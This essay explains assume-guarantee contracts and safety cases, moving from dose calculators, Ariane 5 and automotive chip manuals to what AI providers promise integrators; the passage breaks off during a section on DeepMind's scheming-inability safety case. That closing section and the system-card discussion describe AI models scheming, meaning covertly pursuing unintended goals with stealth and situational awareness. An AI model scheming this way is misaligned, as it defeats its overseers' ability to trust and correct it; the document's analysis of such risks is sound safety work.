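# Assume-guarantee contracts between AI models and their deployments

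## What an assume-guarantee contract is

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system. It pairs an assumption about the part's surroundings with a guarantee about the part's own behaviour. The guarantee must hold whenever the assumption does. Engineers of cars, aircraft and other machines with embedded computers use these contracts to buy parts from different suppliers and to work out, before assembly, what the finished machine will do. General-purpose AI models now reach the public through a similar supply chain, but it is an open question whether the companies that train them can offer such contracts to the companies that build on them.

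Suppose a company, the provider, trains a language model and sells access to it. Another firm, the integrator, uses the model to build a hospital assistant that reads patients' notes and helps nurses order drugs. The model's environment is everything outside it that affects it, including the nurses, the notes, the hospital's other software, and the integrator's own code and instructions. Before the hospital switches the assistant on, somebody ought to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Neither company is well placed to write it alone, because the integrator knows the ward but can't see how the model came to behave as it does, and the provider has tested the model but doesn't know the ward. With a contract between them, the provider could write a component safety case, an argument about the model only,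 which the integrator then uses in its own argument about the assistant. This works if the ward meets the conditions the provider assumed.

The assistant contains a dose calculator as well as a language model. The calculator is an easier first example because it is ordinary code, simple enough to follow completely, while nobody can write down exactly what a language model does. It takes a patient's weight and returns a dose of 10 mg per kilogram (an invented figure for an invented drug). Its supplier assumes that the weight is between 2 and 150 kg.

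### Origins

In *The Algebra of Contracts*, Incer Romeo (2022) traces the practice of attaching conditions to parts of a program to a 1949 document by Alan Turing. Turing proposed that programmers write down definite assertions that someone else could check one at a time. About twenty years later, Tony Hoare built on Robert Floyd's work to develop a logic for these conditions. In this logic, a precondition describes the state before a command runs, a postcondition describes the state after it, and a proof shows that the first leads to the second.

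Preconditions and postconditions are enough to specify a program that runs alone, but not one that runs alongside others, which may send it messages or change its data partway through. In 1981, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published proof rules for networks of processes that exchange messages. Under these rules, each process must meet its specification only as long as the messages it has received meet its assumptions. Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee method of 1983 dealt with programs that share variables. Its rely condition limits what the rest of the system may do to those variables during an operation, and its guarantee condition limits what the operation may do to them. Starting in 1986, Bertrand Meyer brought preconditions and postconditions into everyday programming under the name "design by contract". As in a commercial contract, both sides have obligations. The caller of a routine must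 satisfy the precondition, and the routine's author must ensure the postcondition.

The version that matters most here came out of the car and aircraft industries, where manufacturers had stopped building everything themselves and were discovering errors only when they assembled their suppliers' parts. In *Contracts for System Design*, the standard survey of the field, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) reproduce 2008 market research in which integration and testing was the phase of automotive projects most prone to delay, at 63% of tasks. They blame a good part of this on suppliers who never received a full account of the conditions in which their part would have to work. They argue that designers always make assumptions about the rest of the system, but that these mostly stay hidden, so nobody can check them. Incer Romeo describes contracts as the technical counterpart of the legal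 agreements in a supply chain. An integrator who orders parts against formal contracts knows in advance that the assembled system will meet its specification, provided the parts meet their contracts.

### The definition

The general mathematical form is due to Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, who wrote it for a European research project on embedded systems. They start from runs. A run is a complete history of the values at every connection of a component, and a component M is simply the set of runs it can produce. A contract is a pair

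C = (A, G)

in which the assumption A and the guarantee G are also sets of runs. Write ¬A for all the runs outside A. Then M meets C when

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

that is, when every run of M either satisfies the guarantee or breaks the assumption. Put the other way round, M must have no run in which the assumption holds and the guarantee fails.

For the calculator, A contains the runs in which the incoming weight w is between 2 and 150, and G contains those in which the dose d equals 10w. A run with w = 20 satisfies the contract if d = 200 and breaks it if d = 300. If w = 170, the run is in ¬A, so it satisfies the contract whether the calculator returns 1,700 mg, 50,000 mg or nothing.

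When the environment doesn't satisfy the assumptions A, the supplier has promised nothing, so a patient can be harmed even though every supplier has kept every contract. A supplier can also make almost any guarantee true by assuming more. If no environment can satisfy A, every component meets the contract, including a broken one. A guarantee on its own therefore carries very little information, and anyone comparing two guarantees has to compare their assumptions first.

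Some researchers think that this bare "if A then G" leaves out half of what a contract is for. Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, treat the assumption as a separate requirement on the environment. Their running example is an aircraft's wheel brakes, which must respond to the pedal within 10 time units, assuming that two duplicate pedal signals always agree and that the system never has more than one fault. If the rest of the aircraft can send two signals that disagree, the brakes' contract still holds on the bare reading and there is no error, whereas on Cimatti and Tonetta's reading the design is incorrect and someone has to fix it. The mathematics of the component is the same on both readings, but only theirs counts a broken assumption as somebody's fault, which makes it the useful one for an integrator.

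### What a component can and cannot control

The slides *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015), which Benveniste presented, state the premise of the whole theory: "Components cannot constrain their environment". The 2007 paper builds this into the definitions by dividing a component's connections into those it controls and those it does not. A component has to accept any history on the connections it does not control. The calculator controls d but not w, so its contract cannot stop the number 170 from arriving on w.

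The calculator can, however, control how it responds to a weight outside 2 to 150 kg, so a supplier could rewrite it to display an error and no dose. The new contract assumes nothing about the range and guarantees a little more than the old one. Replacing a contract with one that assumes no more and guarantees no less is called refinement. Formally, C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) when A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G. (This form of the test presupposes that each G already includes ¬A, which can be added without changing which components meet the contract.) When the new contract refines the old one, an integrator can safely put the new calculator wherever the old one was without redoing the argument. A calculator with a more accurate formula that works only from 5 kg upwards would not qualify, because its contract would exclude some babies whom the old one covered.

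To be useful, a contract must be consistent, meaning that some component could meet it, and compatible, meaning that some environment could meet its assumptions. Suppose the calculator's supplier promised a dose of 10 mg per kilogram and also promised never to exceed 1,000 mg. No dose satisfies both promises for a 120 kg patient, so the contract is inconsistent. Under the 2007 definitions, a contract is also inconsistent if the supplier guarantees something about an input, such as that the weights entered will always be sensible, because someone else controls the inputs. Compatibility matters mainly when two contracts are combined.

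### Joining two contracts

A second piece of software, a converter, reads the weight entry from the patient's record and passes a number to the calculator. The converter's supplier assumes nothing and guarantees only that the number will be between 0 and 200 kg, but the calculator needs a number between 2 and 150 kg. Composition means joining the two and working out what the pair guarantees and what it still requires.

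The joint guarantee is easy, since both guarantees must hold: G = G₁ ∩ G₂. The joint assumption takes more thought. The outside world ought to satisfy both A₁ and A₂, but it should get credit for whatever the two parts already do for each other. The formula in the 2007 paper is

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

again with each G taken to include ¬A for its own contract. The second term adds back the runs that cannot occur while both parts keep their word, because the outside world need not worry about those. An equivalent description in the 2015 slides may be easier to hold on to: A is the weakest assumption which, combined with either part's guarantee, secures the other part's assumption.

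For the hospital pair, the first term contains the runs in which w, the number passed between the two programs, is between 2 and 150. The second adds the runs with w below 0 or above 200, which the converter has ruled out. The runs still missing have w from 0 up to 2, or above 150 and up to 200. The assumption left for the environment is that w stays out of these two ranges.

The environment cannot ensure that, because the converter sets w and its contract allows it to send 170 whatever the record contains. The pair therefore fails the strict compatibility test in the 2007 paper, since the joint assumption restricts a value that one of the components controls. The pair passes a looser test in PyCASSE's *Assume-Guarantee (A/G) Contracts*, part of the manual for a contract-checking program, where a contract is compatible if its assumption contains any behaviour at all. The strict test seems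 better for safety, because it exposes a leftover condition that nobody is in a position to meet.

A stronger guarantee from the converter solves this. Its supplier can add that the number passed on equals the entry in the record, except that entries below 0 become 0 and entries above 200 become 200. The leftover condition then becomes a requirement on the system's input, that the record must contain a weight between 2 and 150. The integrator can write this requirement into the hospital's instructions. Alternatively, it can install the calculator that refuses out-of-range weights, which removes the condition but means that some patients get no dose from the machine.

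A third option is to commission a new part to sit between the two. Given the contract wanted for the whole system and the contract of the existing part, the quotient is the least demanding contract that a missing part could meet and still complete the system. According to the 2015 slides, assume-guarantee contracts had no such operation, but Incer Romeo's thesis gives an explicit formula for one. An integrator adding safeguards around a purchased model faces this kind of problem, but can use the formula only if they can write down both contracts.

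A theorem in the 2007 paper states that if M₁ satisfies C₁ and M₂ satisfies C₂, then the two joined together satisfy the composition of C₁ and C₂. This lets the suppliers work without meeting or seeing each other's code.

### Pounds instead of kilograms

The integrator now sells the assistant to a second hospital, whose records hold weights in pounds, and connects it without noticing. A child of 20 kg appears in the record as 44. The converter passes on 44, exactly as its supplier guaranteed. The calculator receives a number between 2 and 150 and returns 440 mg, which is 10 times the number it received. The right dose was 200 mg. Even the improved calculator, the one that refuses weights out of range, helps only with some patients:

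| True weight | Number in the record | Calculator's response | Intended dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg | 3.3 | 33 mg | none (below the supplier's range) |
| 20 kg | 44 | 440 mg | 200 mg |
| 60 kg | 132 | 1,320 mg | 600 mg |
| 80 kg | 176 | error, no dose | 800 mg |

The range check catches patients above about 68 kg but misses everyone lighter, including a premature baby, for whom the supplier never intended the calculator.

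Whether anyone has broken a contract depends on how the suppliers wrote theirs. If the calculator's contract assumes only that it receives a number between 2 and 150, both the assumption and the guarantee hold, and the contract doesn't cover the overdose. The designer had kilograms in mind but left them out of the specification, which is the kind of hidden assumption that Benveniste and his co-authors warn about. A more careful supplier would assume that the number is the patient's actual weight in kilograms and guarantee 10 mg per kilogram. Sending pounds then breaks the assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies. The child still gets the overdose, because the calculator receives only a number that is supposed to equal the patient's weight, and it can't determine from 44 alone which unit was used.

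Other people can find out, though. The integrator can look up the unit setting of the record system before connecting it, or a nurse can weigh a few patients and compare. A checkable assumption is one that a named party can establish by a stated test, before or during deployment. The definition requires a name as well as a test because the same condition can be easy for one party to check and impossible for another, as the unit is here for the integrator and the supplier. (Safety engineers have a related term, the assumption of use, for a condition that a part's supplier requires the integrator to verify and meet.)

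A silent violation is a breach of an assumption that no party detects or reports, so people keep relying on the guarantee. On a general ward, someone would probably discover that the weights are in pounds when the first heavy patient triggers an error message, if the nurse reports the message instead of just retyping the weight. On a children's ward, the message might never appear. The assistant would then be wrong by a factor of 2.2 each time for months, even with a valid contract for every part and a safety case on file.

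Many of the assumptions a model provider would like to make are more like the unit than the range. The text that reaches the model may not show whether the person typing is an adult or really is a nurse.

### Contracts with probabilities

So far, contracts have allowed or forbidden each run on its own, but some promises are about several runs together. Incer Romeo gives the example of security properties such as non-interference, which means roughly that secret inputs don't affect public outputs. Testing this requires comparing several runs, and his thesis extends contracts to cover such properties. An error rate also describes many runs together, and it is usually the strongest promise anyone can make about a language model. For example, if the integrator replaces the converter with a model that extracts the weight from free-text notes, the same note may produce 20 one time and 200 the next.

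*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) adds probability to contracts. A probabilistic contract consists of an ordinary contract, a list of inputs to treat as random, and a probability distribution over the histories of those inputs. A component satisfies the contract at level 0.9 if, with probability 0.9, the random inputs take values for which the guarantee holds whatever values the remaining inputs take. A model's own randomness can be included as another random input. The distribution is part of the contract, not the component, so a model's level of 0.99 for notes from an adult ward is no evidence about notes from a children's ward. Inputs with no stated distribution get worst-case treatment, which suits text that an attacker may have written.

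When two such contracts are joined, their levels multiply, so components at 0.99 and 0.98 give at least 0.9702 together. But Delahaye and Caillaud allow this only if the two sets of random inputs are separate and neither component controls an input that the other treats as random. A pipeline breaks the second condition. If the calculator's figure assumes a distribution of weights, but the weights come from the language model, multiplying the two figures is not justified. Their remedy is to drop the assumed distribution and require the second component to handle whatever the first one sends. Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay (2011), in *Probabilistic Contracts*, later showed how to check satisfaction and refinement by standard verification methods, for properties such as reliability and availability. These methods need a formal description of the component, which a language model lacks.

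A cruder bound does without separate inputs. Suppose the assistant works in three layers: it reads the weight correctly with probability 0.99, chooses the right drug with probability 0.98 and writes the order correctly with probability 0.97. The layers fail with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum, 0.06, and it reaches that figure only if no two ever fail together. So all three hold with probability at least 0.94, or in general

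p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

however the failures relate to one another. If the failures are independent, the probability is the product, 0.941. It can be as high as 0.97 if the two better layers fail only when the weakest one does.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply the bound to agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions. (Contracts can also cover an agent's single tool calls.) With illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, the guaranteed minimum is 0.77 and the product under independence is 0.787. They prefer a third calculation, which is exact and doesn't assume independence. It multiplies the probability that the first layer holds by the probability that the second holds given the first, and then by the probability that the third holds given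 both. The result is also higher if the early layers screen out cases in which the later ones would fail (0.857 in their example), but the conditional probabilities have to be measured.

Independence hardly matters for three good layers, where assuming it raises the probability only from a guaranteed minimum of 0.94 to 0.941, but it matters a great deal for long chains. If an agent takes a hundred steps, each correct with probability 0.99, the probability that every step is correct is 0.37 if the steps are independent, but the guaranteed minimum without that assumption is zero.

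The 0.94 applies only to cases in which the assumption at the outer edge of the system holds. If the second hospital sends pounds for one patient in ten, and nothing is known about how the assistant does on those patients, the floor over all patients falls to 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.85. If nobody knows how often the assumption fails, there is no floor over all patients. The figure also applies only to the mix of inputs and the configuration (model version, instructions, tools and settings) used to measure it. Bensalem and colleagues note that when a provider updates or replaces the model, the contracts keep their structure but every probability has to be estimated again. The estimates are uncertain even for a fixed model, because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it and the usual statistical guarantees for independent samples do not apply. Bensalem and colleagues present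 their bounds as a target for certification, not yet as certificates.

Bensalem and colleagues also want what they call robust contracts, in which a small breach of the assumption would weaken the guarantee in proportion instead of cancelling it. The dose calculator already behaves this way. If the ward's scales read 1% high, the dose is 1% high, and a doctor can decide whether that is tolerable. Robust contracts require a measure of how far the actual conditions are from the assumed ones. For weights, one value can be subtracted from the other, but Bensalem and colleagues report that no adequate measure exists yet for the meaning of instructions and plans written in ordinary language. An integrator who finds that an assumption about the model's inputs has failed therefore cannot calculate a reduced figure for the guarantee from the old one and has to measure again.

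## Reused parts in rockets and cars

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its engineers had taken the guidance unit from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, and the unit's software worked only if the rocket's horizontal speed built up as slowly as Ariane 4's. Nobody had written that condition into the unit's specification. Car manufacturers also use parts designed for another vehicle or for no particular vehicle, but their suppliers list the conditions of use in a manual, and the manufacturer has to check them.

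### Ariane 5 flight 501

The fullest public account is the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The guidance unit, or inertial reference system, measures how the rocket is moving and which way it points, and sends these measurements to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running as a backup.

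Before lift-off, an alignment program in each unit works out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, the program nevertheless kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that controllers could halt the countdown in its last seconds and restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the new rocket would share software with the earlier ones. The program therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of the flight.

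The unit calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity it senses. The software converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, so converting a larger value causes an error. The developers had found seven variables exposed to this danger. To meet a target of 80% for the computer's maximum workload, they protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three either could not physically exceed the limit or would stay far below it, which was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision. But the source code did not include the reason for it, and the Board found that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

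Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start than Ariane 4, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. The horizontal bias in the backup unit passed the limit 36.7 seconds after the main engine ignition command, and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, because the Ariane programme treated errors as random hardware faults, which a second unit could cover. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, running the same code, shut down too. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, the boosters broke away and the self-destruct system fired.

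The Board wrote that the supplier of the guidance unit was "only following the specification given to it". As in the hospital example, where records were in pounds, the supplier met its contract but the system still failed. The second unit depended on the same assumption, so it failed for the same reason.

The shutdown resembles the dose calculator's error message when a weight is out of range. That response is sensible on a ward, because a nurse can work out the dose by hand, but a rocket in flight has nobody to take over. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead. A supplier who doesn't know the system around a part may not know which response to a broken assumption is safe.

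Engineers could have found the mismatch before launch. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against the new trajectory, although it was rigorously tested for the physical conditions it would face. In simulations of the whole flight, the project replaced both guidance units with software models, partly because it considered the real ones fully qualified. After the accident, simulations that combined the unit's real software with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", a list of the restrictions that result from how it was built. The Board believed such a list would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

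### The argument over contracts

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the Ariane 5 accident a "reuse specification error". They propose that the conversion routine should have stated an explicit precondition that the horizontal bias must not exceed a given maximum. A check of this precondition could have raised an alarm during testing or in flight, although they doubt that the workload limit would have allowed the in-flight check. They emphasize documentation most. If the precondition had been clearly documented, they argue, any competent quality team would have checked every use of the routine against it and seen that Ariane 5 did not comply. They call reuse without a contract "sheer folly" and conclude that contracts would probably have prevented the loss.

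Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disagreed. Garlington (1997) points out in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that a precondition raises an alarm in testing only if a test violates it, and nobody was testing the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. Reviewers would also have needed the trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the specification. Garlington also found mistakes in the sample precondition. It applied to a number that was already an integer, but the error occurred while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the failure would have come before the check. It also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would not fit into 16 bits either. A simulation of the whole system with the real unit in place would have revealed the fault without any contract.

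Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) partly agrees with each. He classifies the accident as a requirements error, because a restriction from Ariane 4 was left out of the requirements for Ariane 5, and he doubts that a better programming language is the natural remedy. He still thinks that programmers should have to document the range of data they assume, and that a safety case should examine this documentation, though he adds that inspectors might skim over it anyway.

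Garlington's argument about this accident seems stronger. To check the assumption, someone had to compare the limit in the guidance software with the new rocket's trajectory, and the precondition would have supplied only the limit. That limit, 32,767, is a bound on a number inside the program, so an engineer who knew the trajectory would have needed it translated into a maximum horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds. A written limit can still alert that engineer to the need for a comparison. The Board asked both for explicit restrictions on the use of equipment and for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

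### Parts for an unknown car

A chip maker may sell the same chip for brakes, dashboards and engine controls, often before the buyers have designed the car. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, has a procedure for this.

Safety work under the standard ordinarily starts from the vehicle and moves down to the parts. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), a guideline to the standard, uses an airbag as its example. One hazard is that the airbag inflates without a crash, so the safety goal is that it inflates only in a crash that requires it. Each goal has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A for the least demanding to D for the most. The engineers then decide how to reach the goal, for instance with two independent motion sensors and two independent firing circuits that must both close. They don't know what to require of each sensor and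 each piece of software until they have made this decision.

A supplier who doesn't know the vehicle, and so can't begin with its hazards, can develop a "safety element out of context", which Texas Instruments' *Safety Element Out of Context* (2023) describes as a device designed without knowledge of the final system's safety goals or operation. The supplier assumes what safety requirements a future vehicle would place on the part and what the design around it would be, then develops the part as if those assumptions were true. A maker of motion sensors, for example, might assume that the airbag controller must be alerted to a faulty sensor within a certain time, and that it will read the sensor's fault signal.

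The buyer later compares the assumed requirements with the actual ones and checks whether the part's surroundings are as the supplier assumed. Under Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, the buyer, as the integrator, must verify and fulfil every assumption of use. The supplier lists these assumptions in a safety manual that comes with the part.

### A clock generator and its manual

Microchip, an American chip maker, publishes one such manual for a family of clock generators, which produce the regular electrical pulses that other chips need to stay synchronized. According to Microchip's *Assumed Safety Goals*, their correct function is to supply several reliable clock signals that meet the data sheet. The analysis considers two failure modes: a signal with the wrong properties, such as an inaccurate frequency or improper voltage, and no signal at all.

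Microchip does not know which car will use the generator, so its *Safety Applications* describes an assumed one. In that car, the generator serves a larger chip that runs functions such as the entertainment system and parts of the cockpit display. The larger chip reads the generator's status and can act on an error. The larger chip's main clock comes from a separate oscillator, so the chip keeps working if the generator fails.

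The assumptions of use include the five below, which come from Microchip's *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements* and Microchip's *System-level Software Safety Requirements*.

| Assumption of use | Check that Microchip lists |
|---|---|
| All power supplies have proper bypass capacitors, which steady the voltage | Check the design and operation of the power supply |
| Clock wiring has the correct termination for each signal format and delivers a clean signal | Check that clock signals are present and of good quality |
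| The generator is connected to a chip that reads its status as needed | Monitor the clock signals |
| The integrator's software runs the safety mechanisms that the integrator has chosen | None |
| The integrator's software monitors the status registers, acts on faults and returns to a safe state | None |

An engineer can confirm the first two with a circuit diagram and an oscilloscope, and they will probably stay true for the life of the car. The last two concern the integrator's own code, which Microchip never sees. A later software update could stop the monitoring while the clock signals still looked correct, and nobody would notice the violation until the generator failed.

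The manual also leaves the integrator to decide what the part should do after a fault, a decision the Ariane specification got wrong. Microchip's *Assumed Safe States* explains that the generators have no designated safe state of their own, so the integrator must provide one by other means. Microchip describes what the chip can do, such as holding its last good frequency or stopping its outputs, for the integrator to choose from.

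Alongside the manual, the buyer receives a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, which estimates how often the chip will fail in each way and how many of those failures the safety mechanisms will catch. Microchip assumed in this analysis that the integrator meets every condition. An integrator who doesn't meet one must show that some alternative works about as well, or that the condition is irrelevant to the application, for example because the car does not use that part of the chip. An integrator who can show neither must estimate how much the failure rate rises and how much the fault metrics, which measure protection against faults, get worse. If the integrator does none of these, Microchip's analysis is not valid for that car.

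An integrator of a reused part can repair the assumption, narrow the use of the part, or accept a weaker, quantified guarantee. A plain assume-guarantee contract has no such provisions. Microchip's *Diagnostic Mechanisms* lists a start-up check with an achievable coverage of 60%, meaning that it can detect or control 60% of the failure rate. If the circuit it checks accounted for 10 failures in some period (an invented figure), the check would leave 4 uncovered. Without it, all 10 would be uncovered unless another mechanism caught some. This calculation comes close to the robust contracts that Bensalem and colleagues want for AI agents.

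However, before calling a function irrelevant, the integrator has to show that it is off or that its failure can't spread. Ariane 5 had no use for the alignment program after lift-off, so an engineer could in good faith have left it unchecked. But the program was still running and could shut down the inertial reference unit.

Other industries have similar arrangements under different names. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO adapted the car standard, uses the term "compliant item". STMicroelectronics' *STM32MP1 series safety manual* presents a microprocessor as a compliant item and sets out its safety functions and conditions of use. In railway signalling, EN 50129 provides for a generic product safety case, which covers a product independently of any particular line. The safety case comes with safety-related application conditions that the installer must meet.

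*Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues, 2012) examined the procedure across a supply chain from chip maker to car manufacturer. It found that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it difficult to decide who is responsible for what.

### Strong and weak contracts

Some conditions matter in every vehicle and others only in some. If a supplier puts all of them into a single assumption, a buyer who fails to meet a minor one loses the whole guarantee. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, divides them into two kinds of contract. A strong contract (A, G) has an assumption A that every system using the part must satisfy, so its guarantee G always holds. A weak contract (B, H) adds an optional guarantee H, which holds if the system satisfies B and all the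 strong assumptions.

Their example is software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a bucket at the front, to a preset position. One strong contract assumes that the manufacturer has set a speed limit for this feature between 0 and 20 km/h, and guarantees that the software will switch the feature off whenever the vehicle exceeds that limit. A weak contract guarantees that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the preset position. It assumes an angle sensor accurate to 0.02 radians, a deviation of at most 0.01 radians in the mechanism that moves the arm, and no error in the stored position. The software's own command adds up to 0.01 radians, so the total error is at most 0.04 radians.

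Šljivo and colleagues reuse the software in two machines. The larger one works on closed construction sites, where its tasks do not need high precision. Its manufacturer sets the speed limit at 20 km/h and does not meet the weak contract on position, which is acceptable because an inaccurate stop is not a safety problem there. The smaller machine often works outside construction sites, among other traffic and bystanders. It has a limit of 10 km/h, a better angle sensor and a code that detects corruption of the stored position, so the guarantee of 0.04 radians holds for it. The strong contracts and their evidence apply unchanged to both machines.

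If an assumption fails, the integrator can modify or replace the part, or redesign the system, for example by adding a wrapper that converts signals into the form the part expects. Šljivo and colleagues also say that when a guarantee rests on tests, the assumptions should record the test conditions. Under this rule, a guidance unit proven on Ariane 4 would have come with Ariane 4's trajectory among its assumptions.

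They do not expect to formalise everything. Software can check the formal parts of a contract, but people have to review the informal parts and match the supplier's assumed requirements to the real ones. By their account, ISO 26262 requires suppliers and integrators to consider, assume and validate the information about the context, but does not explain how.

### What the arrangement depends on

Microchip can write a useful manual for a clock generator because the part has a bounded function. The data sheet fully defines a correct signal, and any departure from it falls under one of two failure modes. Before AI providers could supply similar manuals, as some propose, someone would have to find an equivalent of the data sheet for a model that buyers use for work as varied as nursing and software.

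The manual also depends on failure rates, which suppliers state in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation. Texas Instruments (2022) gives a total of 16 FIT for an analog chip, the LM51231-Q1. At that rate, about two chips in a thousand would fail in 130,000 hours, the operating life given in Microchip's *Mission Profile*. The rate is an estimate rather than a measurement. It comes from an industry handbook of reliability data and is adjusted for conditions of use. The conditions that Texas Instruments lists for its safety calculations include the operating profile, the cooling and the neutron radiation, which it sets to the sea-level value for New York City. Microchip recommends that integrators ask it to recalculate the rate for the temperatures in their application. The rate changes with the environment, but engineers can measure the temperature and know how to correct for it.

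FIT rates cover only random hardware failures, such as a connection that wears out. A design mistake causes a systematic failure, which occurs every time the triggering conditions arise. The Ariane software fault was of this kind, and so is much of what goes wrong with a language model, since a model's weights do not wear out. A model's error rate depends on what people type, and engineers have no equivalent of a temperature reading or a reliability handbook for that.

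Chip makers manage systematic failures through rigorous development processes and apply numerical targets only to random failures, as Rajaram explains in *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates per IEC 62380*. A buyer can't inspect those processes, so an assessor does. TÜV Rheinland's *Functional Safety Certificate* for Microchip covers the company's work under parts of ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, including safety management and the development of hardware and software. The certificate gives a car manufacturer a reason to trust the supplier's half of the contract, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer has fitted the capacitors or kept the monitoring software running, so ISO 26262 also includes a vehicle-level functional safety assessment.

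## What a model provider can promise

A car manufacturer that buys a clock generator also gets a safety manual and an estimate of how often the chip will fail. A firm that builds on one of Anthropic's Claude models gets commercial terms, a usage policy and a system card, which reports on the tests Anthropic ran before release. The firm has little else to start a safety case from, so it helps to separate the promises about the model from the conditions on the customer, even though Anthropic did not write these documents as an assume-guarantee contract.

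### Terms of service

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain few warranties. Each side warrants that it has the authority to sign and that signing breaks none of its own corporate rules. As far as the law allows, Anthropic supplies the service and its outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate, complete or fit for a particular purpose. Apart from some intellectual property and misuse claims, neither side can owe the other more than the customer's fees for the past 12 months, and lost profits and other indirect losses do not count. If the hospital integrator pays $30,000 a year for the model and has to pay $2 million in compensation for an overdose caused by a misread patient weight, it could recover at most $30,000 from Anthropic under these terms, even if Anthropic had been negligent.

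Anthropic does pair one guarantee with assumptions. It will defend a customer against claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or the outputs, infringes someone's intellectual property. This protection does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own inputs, from its changes to the outputs, or from combining them with other companies' technology. The protection therefore shrinks in proportion to the customer's part in the problem, much as Bensalem and colleagues would like an AI agent's guarantee to do. Anthropic makes no similar promise to cover a wrong dose.

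Most of the provisions about safety are conditions on the customer. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its use, including where a person should review them, and must tell its own users to check factual statements independently. It must also follow the usage policy and answer reasonable questions about how it uses the service. Anthropic can suspend access, without being liable for the consequences, if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking these rules. A hospital integrator who meets all these conditions still gets no statement about how often the model misreads a weight.

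Anthropic also commits to giving 30 days' notice before ending the agreement without cause, and to not training models on what the customer submits. It only has to make reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension, so the integrator has to plan for a ward whose assistant stops working without warning, just as the buyer of a clock generator has to provide its own safe state.

### System cards

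The integrator has to learn about a model's behaviour from documents such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Some of its conclusions are judgements. For example, Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model having goals its developers did not intend) to be low. Many others compare the model with earlier ones. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

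Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, covers behavioural differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, including in unattended tasks and in refusals by the safeguards. It is probably the closest of these documents to Microchip's manual, although it is meant to help developers get good results rather than to set a limit on bad ones. An integrator who already uses Opus 5 can learn from it what to test before switching. But Opus 5.5 is not a refinement of Opus 5 in the contract sense, because it does worse on some points.

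A rate that a provider publishes may not hold for a particular customer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at the launch of another model in June 2026, reports that Fable 5's safeguards, which hand some queries to a weaker model, trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards react to topics such as cybersecurity, so a firm that sells security software should expect to trigger them far more often than a recipe app. Results also depend on how a test is set up. Anthropic ran its agentic safety tests of Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so those results describe a different configuration from the one it sells.

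Outside evaluators add some evidence, though not necessarily on the questions an integrator has. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks to find out whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties or whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

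### RobotCorp and the DeepMind argument

Google DeepMind has published something closer to a component safety case. In 2025, its researchers Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two branches of the argument. The first is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that tests on stand-in tasks show that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

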